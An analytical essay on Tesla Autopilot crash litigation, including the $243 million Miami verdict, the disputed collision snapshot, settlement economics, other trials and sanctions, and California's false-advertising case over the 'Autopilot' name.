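A jury can therefore make it expensive to ignore advice that the NTSB has no power to enforce. This also limits what a firm gains by avoiding tests whose results might later appear in court, since it can't stop a federal investigator from sending it a letter about a hazard.

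### The missing recording

When a Tesla crashes, the car's computer saves the camera and sensor data in a file called a collision snapshot, sends it to Tesla and marks the car's copy for deletion. Tesla can turn a snapshot into a video of what the car detected and what it planned to do. The plaintiffs wanted that video most of all, but for a long time Tesla told them it couldn't make one. The dates below come from Thadani and Siddiqui and from Bloom's ruling on the dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

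| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The car uploads the snapshot within moments of the crash, and Tesla's servers confirm receipt |
| About June 2019 | A police investigator takes the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician tells him the data is corrupted |
| May 2023 | The plaintiffs begin asking for the crash data and video in discovery |
| March and May 2024 | At two court hearings the plaintiffs press for the data. Tesla says it has nothing more |
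| August 2024 | The plaintiffs get the computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol |
| October 2024 | Their experts recover the snapshot, along with proof that Tesla received it |
| April 2025 | Bloom rules on whether to punish Tesla |

A hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, found the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers flew him to Miami, where he opened a copy of the computer's memory and located the key data within minutes. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had earlier proposed powering the unit on to see what it held, which he opposed because doing so could have overwritten the evidence.

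Tesla conceded that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. It said it had searched under the two identifiers it normally uses, found nothing, and reasonably concluded that the car had never sent the file. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy". The plaintiffs believed that Tesla had hidden the data and tried to destroy it. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. The service technician swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla later withdrew that account because its own records contradicted it.

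The plaintiffs asked Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla outright, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective for the purposes of the trial. Penalties that severe normally require wilful disobedience or bad faith, and carelessness isn't enough. Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that the failure was intentional. She ordered Tesla to reimburse what the plaintiffs had spent on getting the data themselves. (A harsher order of October 2025, which found "deliberate disregard" of court orders, came from a different Florida judge in a different wrongful-death suit against Tesla, as Electrek reported.)

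A penalty like this gives a company little reason on its own to search hard. If the other side never finds the file, the company pays nothing, and if it does, the company pays for the search. Tesla probably lost more because the jurors heard the whole story. Someone familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute likely had a "significant impact on the verdict", though the verdict doesn't show how much.

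Recovering the data also took luck. The police had kept the wrecked car's computers for five years, and the plaintiffs found a hacker who was one of the few outsiders able to read them. He says that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he couldn't do it again.

Smith told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" the snapshot because it showed that McGee had plenty of time to react. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, thought the same video showed that the car detected the end of the road and didn't warn its driver. Both descriptions are accurate, which makes the motive for concealment less clear than the plaintiffs claimed. It's also a good reason for a company not to be the only party holding the evidence.

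### How the award adds up

The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and about $59 million for the Benavides side. It found Tesla 33% at fault, which made Tesla's share a little under $43 million. The remaining $86 million or so was the share of McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

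Comparative fault therefore reduced the compensatory damages Tesla owed by two-thirds but did not reduce the punitive damages. Blaming the driver, in the manual or in court, protects a company much less once a jury finds that it acted recklessly.

Tesla refused to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Leaving legal fees aside, refusing made financial sense if Tesla's chance of losing, multiplied by the cost of losing, was less than $60 million. The cost turned out to be $243 million, which gives a break-even chance of 60 ÷ 243, or about 25%. Tesla couldn't have known that cost in advance, and the break-even chance depends heavily on how large a judgment it expected if it lost.

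| If Tesla loses, it pays | Total | Settling is cheaper if the chance of losing exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Its share of compensation plus $200m, as the jury decided | $243m | 25% |
| Its share plus punitive damages of three times that share | $170m | 35% |
| Its share plus punitive damages equal to that share | $85m | 70% |
| Its share only | $43m | Never: losing costs less than settling |

Other costs change the threshold. If taking the case through trial cost Tesla $10 million, an invented figure, the break-even chance of losing falls to about 21%. A defeat can also encourage other plaintiffs. Within weeks of this one, shareholders in Texas had cited it in a lawsuit accusing Tesla of defrauding investors. But a company that settles one crash for $60 million may have to pay more for the next. If Tesla put that effect at $40 million and ignored the other costs, refusing to settle was reasonable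 up to a 41% chance of losing.

Tesla's trial record was weak evidence about whether 25% was a plausible estimate. By Thadani and Siddiqui's count, Tesla had won both of its earlier trials over alleged design flaws and had settled at least four other cases. But a defendant with a 40% chance of losing each trial would still win two in a row more than a third of the time. This case also had bystanders as victims, and the judge had allowed punitive damages.

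Without punitive damages, Tesla would have been right to refuse the $60 million settlement offer however likely it was to lose. The offer was worth considering because evidence that the company had ignored a warning and exaggerated its product exposed it to those damages. This is awkward for disclosure, because the more damaging a company's files are, the more it should be willing to pay to keep a case away from a jury.

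The plaintiffs also refused to settle. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister Neima told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had turned down a confidential settlement offer from Tesla, passing up "a lot of money". They wanted the public to know how the company had treated them. Economic models of settlement usually assume that both sides care only about money. If these plaintiffs had, the snapshot story might never have become public.

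### Tesla's case against the verdict

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom in a 71-page motion to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that no vehicle on sale anywhere in 2019 could have prevented the crash. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, had supported this with tests that recreated the scene at night on a track, with cars heading for the side of a parked Tahoe at about McGee's speed. (Bloom excluded a set of daytime tests at 25 mph as too unlike the crash.) The driver-assistance systems were off in all the test cars because Tesla maintained that McGee's foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot.

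These tests are reasonable evidence that automatic braking in 2019 could not handle this situation. They don't bear on the plaintiffs' other two theories. A geofence would have kept Autopilot off on that road, and stricter monitoring might have suspended McGee from using it weeks earlier. Tesla responded that nothing in its design made McGee pick up his phone, and that he could have crashed in the same way with Autopilot off. The jury evidently didn't think this argument excused the company, but the experts' concessions make it the strongest part of Tesla's case.

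The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, also argues that geofencing, camera-based monitoring and braking for hazards outside the lane were not industry custom in 2019. The plaintiffs reply that Cadillac was already selling a geofenced system. Both claims can be true, but Florida judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made, and a feature that one competitor sells is plainly possible even if most carmakers have not adopted it. If custom set the limit, carmakers could avoid liability by all being slow to adopt safety features.

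Tesla and the Chamber say that the verdict punishes a company for adding a safety feature. They argue that a maker that had never offered Autopilot would not have faced this lawsuit, and that the jury in effect told Tesla that because it had included one new technology, it should have included several more. They predict that manufacturers will respond by leaving such features out and that people will die as a result. The Chamber gives an example of the trade-offs: a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

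That example works for automatic braking but not for a geofence, which adds no new hazard on the roads where the system still runs. A maker worried about this kind of verdict can also enforce the limits already printed in its manual, which is cheaper than abandoning the product. The worry about unpredictable punishment is harder to dismiss, because a company that can't tell a $43 million risk from a $243 million one may hold back a feature that would have saved lives on balance. Tesla noted that the punitive award was almost 10,000 times the comparable federal civil penalty of $21,000 per vehicle. The award was far outside the regulator's scale, but a penalty that small gives a carmaker little to fear in a case about one car.

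Tesla also objected to what the jury heard, calling the fight over the snapshot a "sideshow" and saying that Musk's remarks about future self-driving cars had nothing to do with a 2019 Model S. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defense law firm WSHB, attributes much of the punitive award to marketing evidence, which the plaintiffs could use because Bloom had let the punitive claim go forward. If other companies read the case that way, they have a reason to say less about what their systems can do, but not necessarily to say more about what the systems can't do.

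Don Slavik, a plaintiffs' lawyer with other cases pending against Tesla, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the jury was telling the company to change, and that it would probably take more verdicts before it did.

### The appeal and the Florida bill

In a decision made public on 20 February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

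Several outside groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. Two signatories of the Chamber's brief are more surprising in a case about a car. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association represents insurers, who pay a good deal of liability costs, and NetChoice represents online businesses. The brief warns about liability for "any product with a new technology", and NetChoice's signature suggests that internet companies think the outcome could affect them.

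The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They and Tesla rely on a Florida statute that caps punitive damages at three times compensation, and they argue that only Tesla's share of the compensation counts. That would set the cap at about $128 million and reduce the punitive damages by $72 million. If the full $129 million in compensation counted, the cap would be $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to the amount of its own share, about $43 million, and that Florida law allows none in this case.

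Carmakers can also try to reduce their liability by changing the law. Florida's Senate Bill 1616, filed by the Republican senator Tom Leek, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in the Judiciary Committee on 13 March 2026, but Leek can file it again next session. Electrek reported that, according to state records, one of Tesla's lobbying firms in Florida had recently begun working for it on the bill's subject.

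## Other crash lawsuits: defence wins, settlements and discovery disputes

The Miami Herald reported that the Miami verdict was Tesla's first loss in three Autopilot trials. Most other lawsuits over driver assistance have ended in a defence win or a confidential settlement, and the public has learned much less from them.

### Two defence verdicts in California

Justine Hsu's Model S swerved into a kerb in 2019 while Autopilot was on. She said the airbag fractured her jaw, knocked out teeth and damaged nerves in her face, and she sought more than $3 million for alleged design defects in Autopilot and the airbag. In April 2023, after a three-week trial in Los Angeles, the jury awarded her nothing, according to KSL's *Tesla wins bellwether trial over Autopilot car crash*. The jurors also found that Tesla had not intentionally failed to disclose facts, a question juries rarely get to answer so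 directly.

Two jurors in the Hsu case explained their thinking to Roy, Levine and Jin (2023), in *Tesla's Autopilot never claimed to be self-pilot*. One said Tesla had been "adamant about a driver needing to always be aware", and the foreperson pointed to the car's visual and audible warnings. Hsu's lawyer, Donald Slavik, answered that the car alerted her to put her hands on the wheel less than a second before it hit the kerb. That is too late for a driver to react, so the warnings seem to have helped Tesla mainly by establishing in advance that the driver was in charge.

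Tesla also argued that Hsu had used Autopilot on city streets although the manual warned against it. A similar instruction helped the plaintiffs in the Miami case, probably because the couple on Card Sound Road had never agreed to any terms, whereas Hsu had ignored the instruction herself.

The second trial concerned a 2019 crash east of Los Angeles. Micah Lee's Model 3 left a highway at 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son, were badly hurt. They asked for $400 million plus punitive damages. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that Autopilot might not have been on. Tests found alcohol in his blood, but below the legal limit, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Autopilot Tech Found Not to Blame in Fatal Crash*.

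The jury found for Tesla on 31 October 2023 by nine votes to three, the narrowest margin California allows in a civil case. But Reuters' *Tesla wins first US Autopilot trial involving fatal crash* (2023) explained that the only question on the verdict form was whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering. The jurors never decided whether Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to misuse it. Matthew Wansley, a law professor and former general counsel of a self-driving startup, told Reuters he would have found the question confusing.

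Tesla won this case even though the plaintiffs showed the jury a 2017 Tesla safety analysis that listed an "incorrect steering command" as a defect. Tesla's lawyer said that engineers write such analyses to deal with anything that could theoretically go wrong, and the company later changed Autopilot so that it could not make the turn in question. The verdict is mildly reassuring for companies that fear honest internal documents will lose them lawsuits, although a 9–3 vote with $400 million at stake would not reassure everyone.

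Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said the two verdicts showed jurors still focused on "a human in the driver's seat being where the buck stops". The Miami jury partly shared that view, putting two-thirds of the fault on the driver, but it rejected the argument that a driver's fault leaves none for the manufacturer.

### Banner and the protection of industry custom

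Jeremy Banner died in Florida in 2019 when his Model 3 drove under a tractor-trailer that was crossing the highway. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier and set it to 69 mph, 14 mph above the limit. The car detected no steering, braking or acceleration from him in the last eight seconds before the crash, and it did not brake either.

The trial judge let Banner's estate add a claim for punitive damages. The judge cited evidence that Tesla knew about the danger of cross traffic and hadn't fixed it, let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic, and monitored drivers through the steering wheel instead of a camera. A state appeals court reversed that decision in February 2025. Judge Kuntz (2025), in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, wrote that even gross negligence isn't enough for punitive damages under Florida's manslaughter standard. The court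 found that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and complied with all industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse, as was industry practice.

The warnings were specific. Before first using the steering function, Banner had to accept a message stating that it was designed for highways with a centre divider and no cross-traffic. The message also explained that Tesla called the feature a beta version "to encourage a higher level of vigilance".

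Treating industry custom as a defence makes some sense here. A company that does what its competitors do is less likely to be reckless in the way that manslaughter requires, and a company that lags behind them has a reason to catch up. But carmakers set the custom themselves, so the first to fit a better camera pays for it and gets no extra protection from punitive damages. Complying with regulations doesn't show much either, because the United States had no federal performance requirement for driver monitoring. The court gave Tesla credit for its warnings, which are the cheapest of the safety measures.

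The court also said that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that didn't exist. That reasoning applies better to an emergency brake that can recognise a trailer from the side than to geofencing, which Cadillac was already selling. Four months later, Judge Bloom let the punitive claim in the Miami case go ahead under the same standard. In California, a judge allowed punitive damages and misrepresentation claims to go to trial over the death of 15-year-old Jovani Maldonado after a Tesla on Autopilot hit his family's pickup, according to *Tesla Faces Fraudulent Misrepresentation and Punitive Damages for First Time*, a statement by the plaintiffs' law firm Singleton Schreiber.

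*Banner* has a mixed effect on disclosure. Barring punitive damages makes it less risky for a company to write a damaging memo, but it gives plaintiffs less reason to look for the memo and the company less reason to act on it. After the punitive claim was barred, the estate settled with Tesla on confidential terms shortly before the Miami trial began (Claims Journal, 2025).

### Tesla's account of the Huang crash

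Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was driving to work in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 when his Model X steered out of its lane on Autopilot and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. He died in hospital. Within a week, Tesla published data from the car and said that the car hadn't detected Huang's hands on the wheel for the six seconds before the crash, and that he had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view of the barrier.

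On 10 April Tesla went further, in a statement that Live Science's *What's to Blame for Fatal Tesla Crash?* printed in full. It said the crash could only have happened because Huang wasn't paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". It argued that "the fundamental premise of both moral and legal liability is a broken promise", and that it had broken none because it always tells drivers to stay alert.

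Huang received those warnings, two visual and one audible, more than 15 minutes before the crash, according to preliminary NTSB findings in ABC7 News' *Was Mountain View Tesla crash a failure of Autopilot, automatic braking systems?*. In the final minute, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 34 seconds. Tesla was right that the car had warned him, but most readers would have taken its statement to mean that the warnings came just before the crash.

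Tesla also told the public that Huang knew Autopilot was unreliable at that exact spot and used it there anyway. NTSB documents later confirmed that the car had steered towards the same place on earlier trips and that he had corrected it, ABC7 News reported. This is evidence that Huang took a risk, but equally that the system made the same dangerous mistake several times on the same road, which Tesla didn't emphasize in its statement.

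The NTSB objected to Tesla making any public statement about the crash, because companies that join its investigations as parties contribute technical help and promise not to release information about the crash. Musk defended his company's approach on Twitter, writing that "Tesla releases critical crash data affecting public safety immediately & always will" (Fortune, 2018). On 11 April the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told Musk that Tesla was no longer a party. In a letter the next day, the NTSB (2018) called Tesla's statement "incomplete, analytical in nature" and said that it speculated about the cause. Tesla said it had withdrawn. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, wrote that it did so to pre-empt its removal.

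Tesla has a reasonable argument for releasing crash data early, since investigations take a long time and other drivers could use the facts sooner. But Musk's promise of immediate release is hard to reconcile with the missing recording in the Miami case. Together, the cases fit the prediction that a seller volunteers favourable data and makes others fight for the rest. They are only two cases, though, and Judge Bloom did not find that Tesla had hidden the Miami file deliberately.

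The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* found that Autopilot steered into the area before the barrier because of its limitations. It found that Huang did not respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. The report also found that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring contributed to his inattention, and that his injuries were worse because California's highway authorities had not repaired a crash cushion that another car had destroyed.

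Huang's family sued in 2019. Their lawyers wanted to use recordings of Musk promoting Autopilot, but Tesla would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, arguing that a famous person like Musk might be the target of deepfakes. Judge Evette Pennypacker called this "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify for up to three hours about which statements were his (Nayak and O'Kane, 2023, *Elon Musk's lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety could be deepfakes*). She refused to punish Tesla for its other answers in discovery, writing that "in some cases, plaintiffs simply do not like the answers received."

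Tesla settled the case for an undisclosed sum on 8 April 2024, a day before the trial was due to start, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024). Because the NTSB had already published its findings, the public knows far more about this crash than about most that end in settlement.

### The fire-truck settlement

At about 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck parked across lanes of Interstate 680 in California at roughly 70 mph. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injured his brother Caleb. The lawsuit claimed that Tesla and Musk had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, and that Tesla had concealed information. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria let the misrepresentation claim go forward but dismissed the concealment claim, according to Electrek's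 *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*.

Tesla settled the Mendoza case in September 2026 for a confidential amount and on confidential terms. At a trial, the jury would have had to decide whether Musk's statements were false and whether Mendoza had relied on them. Lawyers would also have examined the car's data, as they did in the Miami case. The public has no comparable account of what Mendoza's car detected or how he had previously used Autopilot.

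Such settlements are weaker evidence than admissions, though Electrek, a trade site that is often critical of Tesla, reads them as admissions. Once punitive damages are a realistic prospect, Tesla could become willing to pay far more to settle the same case, even if it has learned nothing new about the crash.

Confidential settlements don't always keep the facts hidden. In 2026 Tesla also settled a suit over the death of Johna Story, 71. A Model Y using Full Self-Driving killed her in Arizona in 2023 while she was helping direct traffic in blinding sun glare. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, Bloomberg's reporters had already reconstructed the crash from videos and photographs obtained through public-records requests, and NHTSA had opened an investigation into the system's performance in poor visibility.

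### Penalties for withholding evidence

The harshest findings about Tesla's conduct in a crash case come from a lawsuit that did not involve Autopilot. Nicholas Garcia, 20, and Jazmin Alcala, 19, died in Coral Gables, Florida, in 2021 after their Model 3 hit a hump in the road at high speed. Their families wanted Tesla's tests of how the car's underside withstands impacts.

Judge Michael Robinson ordered Tesla in November 2023 to produce test documents on real driving conditions. Its lawyer said that it already had. In June 2025 Tesla wrote that it could not locate any of the incident reports that its own test procedures required. It had thousands of pages of them, and a Tesla witness testified that staff could find them by clicking on links. Four days before a hearing that July, Tesla handed over about 123,000 pages without their file names or metadata. In his order of 24 October 2025, Robinson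 called Tesla's claim about the reports "not credible" and found that the company had stripped this information from the pages to make them harder to use. He made Tesla pay the families' legal and expert costs from the misconduct and warned that he might strike its defences if it continued. Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for 'willful' and 'deliberate' violations in fatal crash lawsuit* quotes the order at length, and Bolado (2025) also reported the ruling in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*.

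The families returned to court in 2026 to ask for sanctions that would end the case in their favour, according to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*. In August a special magistrate, a retired judge helping the court, recommended milder sanctions, according to *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire* on flyingpenguin, a blog hostile to Tesla. He proposed more legal fees and an adverse instruction, which lets jurors assume that evidence a party withheld would have hurt it. Tesla's lawyer told the magistrate that the problems were "copying errors, misunderstandings and false starts" and that the company had not intentionally withheld anything.

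Under an adverse instruction, jurors treat a company that withheld evidence as Grossman expected buyers to treat a silent seller, by assuming the worst. This deters withholding much better than an order to pay costs, because a company gains little by hiding a bad test if the jury will assume that it was bad anyway.

Judges can go further. *Tesla Held Liable for Fraud in Solar Roof Lawsuit After Sanctions* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a judge deemed Tesla liable for fraud in a lawsuit over its solar roofs after repeated failures in discovery, leaving only the damages for trial. But such penalties come late. Robinson's first sanction came almost two years after the order that Tesla violated, and many crash cases settle before a judge imposes a penalty.

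The same blog describes a dispute over a file in which Tesla tracks similar incidents. Tesla says the file is privileged, meaning the other side can't see it, because its lawyers directed the work. The families argue that the privilege doesn't apply because federal law requires carmakers to report such incidents. If Tesla wins the argument, other companies will have a reason to put lawyers in charge of their safety records.

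### Drivers who face prosecution

Civil juries can divide responsibility, but a criminal court has to find a driver guilty or not guilty. Robertson mentions the prosecution of Kevin George Aziz Riad, whose Tesla, allegedly on Autopilot, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", the human who absorbs the blame for a shared failure, applies most clearly to drivers in Riad's position. It applies only if the operator had limited control. A driver who looks away from the road after months of smooth driving is partly responding to how the product behaves, but he has also broken a rule he knew. Huang fits the idea only in part because he was probably playing a game, but Tesla publicly placed nearly all the blame on him for a crash that the NTSB traced to several causes.

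Sometimes the maker's usual explanation, that the driver was at fault, is right. On 19 June 2026 a Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and went through the front wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, Michael Butler, told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been on. Avila's family sued Butler and Tesla within a week, seeking more than $1 million plus punitive damages (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). In July the authorities charged Butler with manslaughter (Global News, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*). Law360 reported that the NTSB found he had overridden Autopilot, which undercuts his account.

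Butler's account may have been an honest mistake, but drivers in his situation have an obvious reason to blame the car, just as the maker has a reason to blame the driver. Data from the car can settle many of these disputes. It cleared Autopilot in Katy and hurt Tesla's defence in Miami. An independent agency's reading of the data is more convincing than either party's.

"The driver overrode it" can also describe very different crashes. Butler pressed the accelerator to the floor, while George McGee pressed it only to go faster than Autopilot allowed, and his car kept steering itself.

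### Which cases reach a jury

These cases are not a fair sample of crashes, or even of lawsuits.

| Case | Who was hurt | How it ended | Main evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Umeda* | Pedestrian in Japan | Dismissed in 2020 | Very little |
| *Hsu* | Driver | Tesla won at trial, April 2023 | Trial testimony |
| *Molander* | Driver and passengers | Tesla won at trial, October 2023 | Trial testimony and an internal analysis |
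| *Huang* | Driver | Settled the day before trial, April 2024 | NTSB findings and pretrial rulings |
| *Banner* | Driver | Punitive claim barred, then settled, July 2025 | NTSB findings and the appeal ruling |
| *Benavides* | Two bystanders | Plaintiffs won $243 million, August 2025 | Three weeks of testimony and many documents |
| *Story* | Bystander | Settled, 2026 | Public records and NHTSA's investigation |
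| *Mendoza* | Driver and passenger | Settled, September 2026 | The complaint and a pretrial ruling |

Weak cases usually end early, because a lawyer declines to take them or a judge dismisses them before the company has handed over much evidence. Strong cases tend to go further, so the company has often produced its documents by the time it offers money and asks for confidentiality. Other cases end for reasons unrelated to their strength. According to *Driving Uncertainty*, a post on the Michigan Technology Law Review's website, *Umeda* ended without a federal court in California considering the merits, because the court thought the dispute belonged in another country's courts.

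The cases that reach trial could be a misleading sample of all lawsuits. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company faces 100 lawsuits and its system's design was partly to blame in 50. The company settles 45 of those, and 30 of the other 50 also end before trial. Juries then hear five justified cases and 20 weak ones. If they decide every case correctly, the company wins 80% of its trials, although half of the lawsuits were justified. Tesla's early wins are therefore compatible with a good product, a bad product or a careful choice of which cases to fight.

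The documents that become public are also a skewed sample. They come mostly from cases in which both sides thought they could win, and from a few plaintiffs, such as the Benavides family, who turned down settlement money. Some files from settled cases probably contain something worse, but a company may also settle a case it would probably win because the victim is a child or its chief executive would have to testify.

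The other main limitation is that nearly every case involves Tesla. Robertson lists several suits involving other makers' technology. A customer in Texas said a Honda salesperson told the driver during a demonstration to let the automatic brakes stop the car, and that the brakes failed to stop it. In Florida, a dealership employee allegedly hit a tree while demonstrating a system called "Eye Sight". Another suit alleged that a Mercedes-Benz failed to prevent a collision. These disputes concern collision avoidance, not Level 2 steering and speed control.

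Tesla may attract more lawsuits because more of its customers use these systems, because of its advertising, or because its driver monitoring was weaker for years. Other makers may also settle before anyone files a suit. The cases don't show which of these explanations are right, so they show a good deal about how one unusually combative company responds to lawsuits but much less about how Ford or General Motors would.

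## Cases about names and advertising

Regulators and buyers have accused Tesla of misleading people about what its cars could do, or would soon do. They can bring such cases without waiting for a crash. These cases also depend less on a company's private files than crash cases do, because most of the evidence is on websites, in videos and in speeches.

### Promises and warnings

Tesla described its cars differently in its publicity than in its warnings. The wording below comes from the pretrial order in the Miami case, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida; *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025), Judge Rita Lin's ruling on a lawsuit by Tesla buyers in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California; and the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Accusation* (2022), which opened the agency's case.

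| Date | Publicity | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A video told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Musk said every new Tesla had the hardware for Level 5 | On its website, Tesla said self-driving would depend on software validation and regulatory approval |
| April 2019 | Musk predicted that by the next year, at the latest, a human who intervened would make the car less safe | In the Model S manual, Tesla limited the steering function to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver" |
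| Mid-2022 | On its website, Tesla said owners would only need to get in, and the car would check their calendar for the destination | In a disclaimer, Tesla said the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous" |

Musk made many such statements in the three years before the Key Largo crash. In September 2016 he said that the radar would notice anything large or dense in the road, even an "alien spaceship", and that with the steering function on, the car would most likely brake to a stop. In 2017 he told a TED audience that in about two years owners could sleep while their cars drove. On 23 April 2019, two days before George McGee's Tesla hit the parked Tahoe, he compared a driver who intervenes to an old-fashioned lift operator working a lever.

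Bloom summarised that last set of remarks as a claim that Autopilot did not need driver monitoring, which overstates what he said. He thought Tesla would need to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months. Most of his boldest statements were forecasts like this one, which are hard to prove false when they are made.

The video undermined the warnings more directly. Tesla warned in the manual that failing to supervise the car could cause injury or death, but told viewers in the video that the driver was there to satisfy the law. Anyone who believed that could reasonably treat each reminder to hold the wheel as a formality. The claim was also untrue of the car in the video, since a Tesla crashed during filming.

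A disclaimer can protect a maker in court even if customers ignore it, as Tesla's warnings did in the Hsu trial. It reduces sales only if buyers take it seriously, so a maker does best commercially when jurors take its warnings literally and customers don't. Customers paid $8,000 to $15,000 for Full Self-Driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The disclaimer described a system that needs constant supervision, so presumably much of the price was for the future that Musk described. This can happen without anyone planning it, because lawyers write the warnings, the chief executive gives the talks, and the company has little reason to reconcile the two until someone sues.

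### California's case against the names

Consumer groups objected to Autopilot's marketing years before a regulator acted. On 23 May 2018, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US regulator of deceptive advertising, to investigate. They wrote to its chairman, Joseph Simons, that Tesla had made it reasonable for owners to believe a car with Autopilot could drive itself.

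Bloom's order in the Miami case mistakenly attributes those words to Simons, the FTC's chairman. They come from the groups' letter to him, which the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted on the day they sent it. An accusation by the chairman would be much stronger evidence against Tesla than a letter asking him to look into the matter. In a second letter, to the California DMV, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2019) complained that neither agency had acted and that three Americans were now dead.

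The DMV began investigating in May 2021 and filed its accusation in July 2022. It sought to suspend or revoke Tesla's dealer licence and to make Tesla compensate anyone who had lost money. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to Tesla's claim that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV acknowledged that Tesla had published disclaimers, but argued that they contradicted the advertising and so did "not cure the violation".

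Tesla's main defence was that it had told buyers the features need an attentive driver. Its lawyers pointed to numerous disclosures of this at a hearing in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). They also argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they already could. The administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, refused to throw the case out before the DMV had presented its evidence.

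Tesla also argued that the state's advertising rules restricted truthful speech, in breach of the First Amendment. It further claimed to have relied on the DMV's "implicit approval", because the agency had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016 and had never objected. This second argument has some appeal, because it is unfair to punish a company for something its regulator has knowingly tolerated for years. But if courts accepted it, a company would be better protected the longer its regulator took to act, and a slow agency could lose its power to correct a misleading name.

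After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge decided against Tesla. Electrek reported that the judge considered consumer surveys and the marketing itself. The judge placed the word "Autopilot" in "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead customers while keeping some deniability, though the judge did not find the word "unambiguously false". This describes well how a suggestive name and a careful disclaimer work together, because the company can always point to the innocent meaning.

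The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. The dealer suspension was a serious threat because Tesla sells directly to customers and has no independent dealers to keep selling its cars.

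Tesla complied. It discontinued its Autopilot product in January 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). On 17 February, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

By then Tesla had sued to overturn the decision, in a complaint dated 13 February (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*). Tesla called the order "deeply flawed" (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*) and argued that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused. Complying while suing makes sense, because dropping the name kept the showrooms open and the lawsuit could remove an official finding of false advertising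 that other plaintiffs would like to quote.

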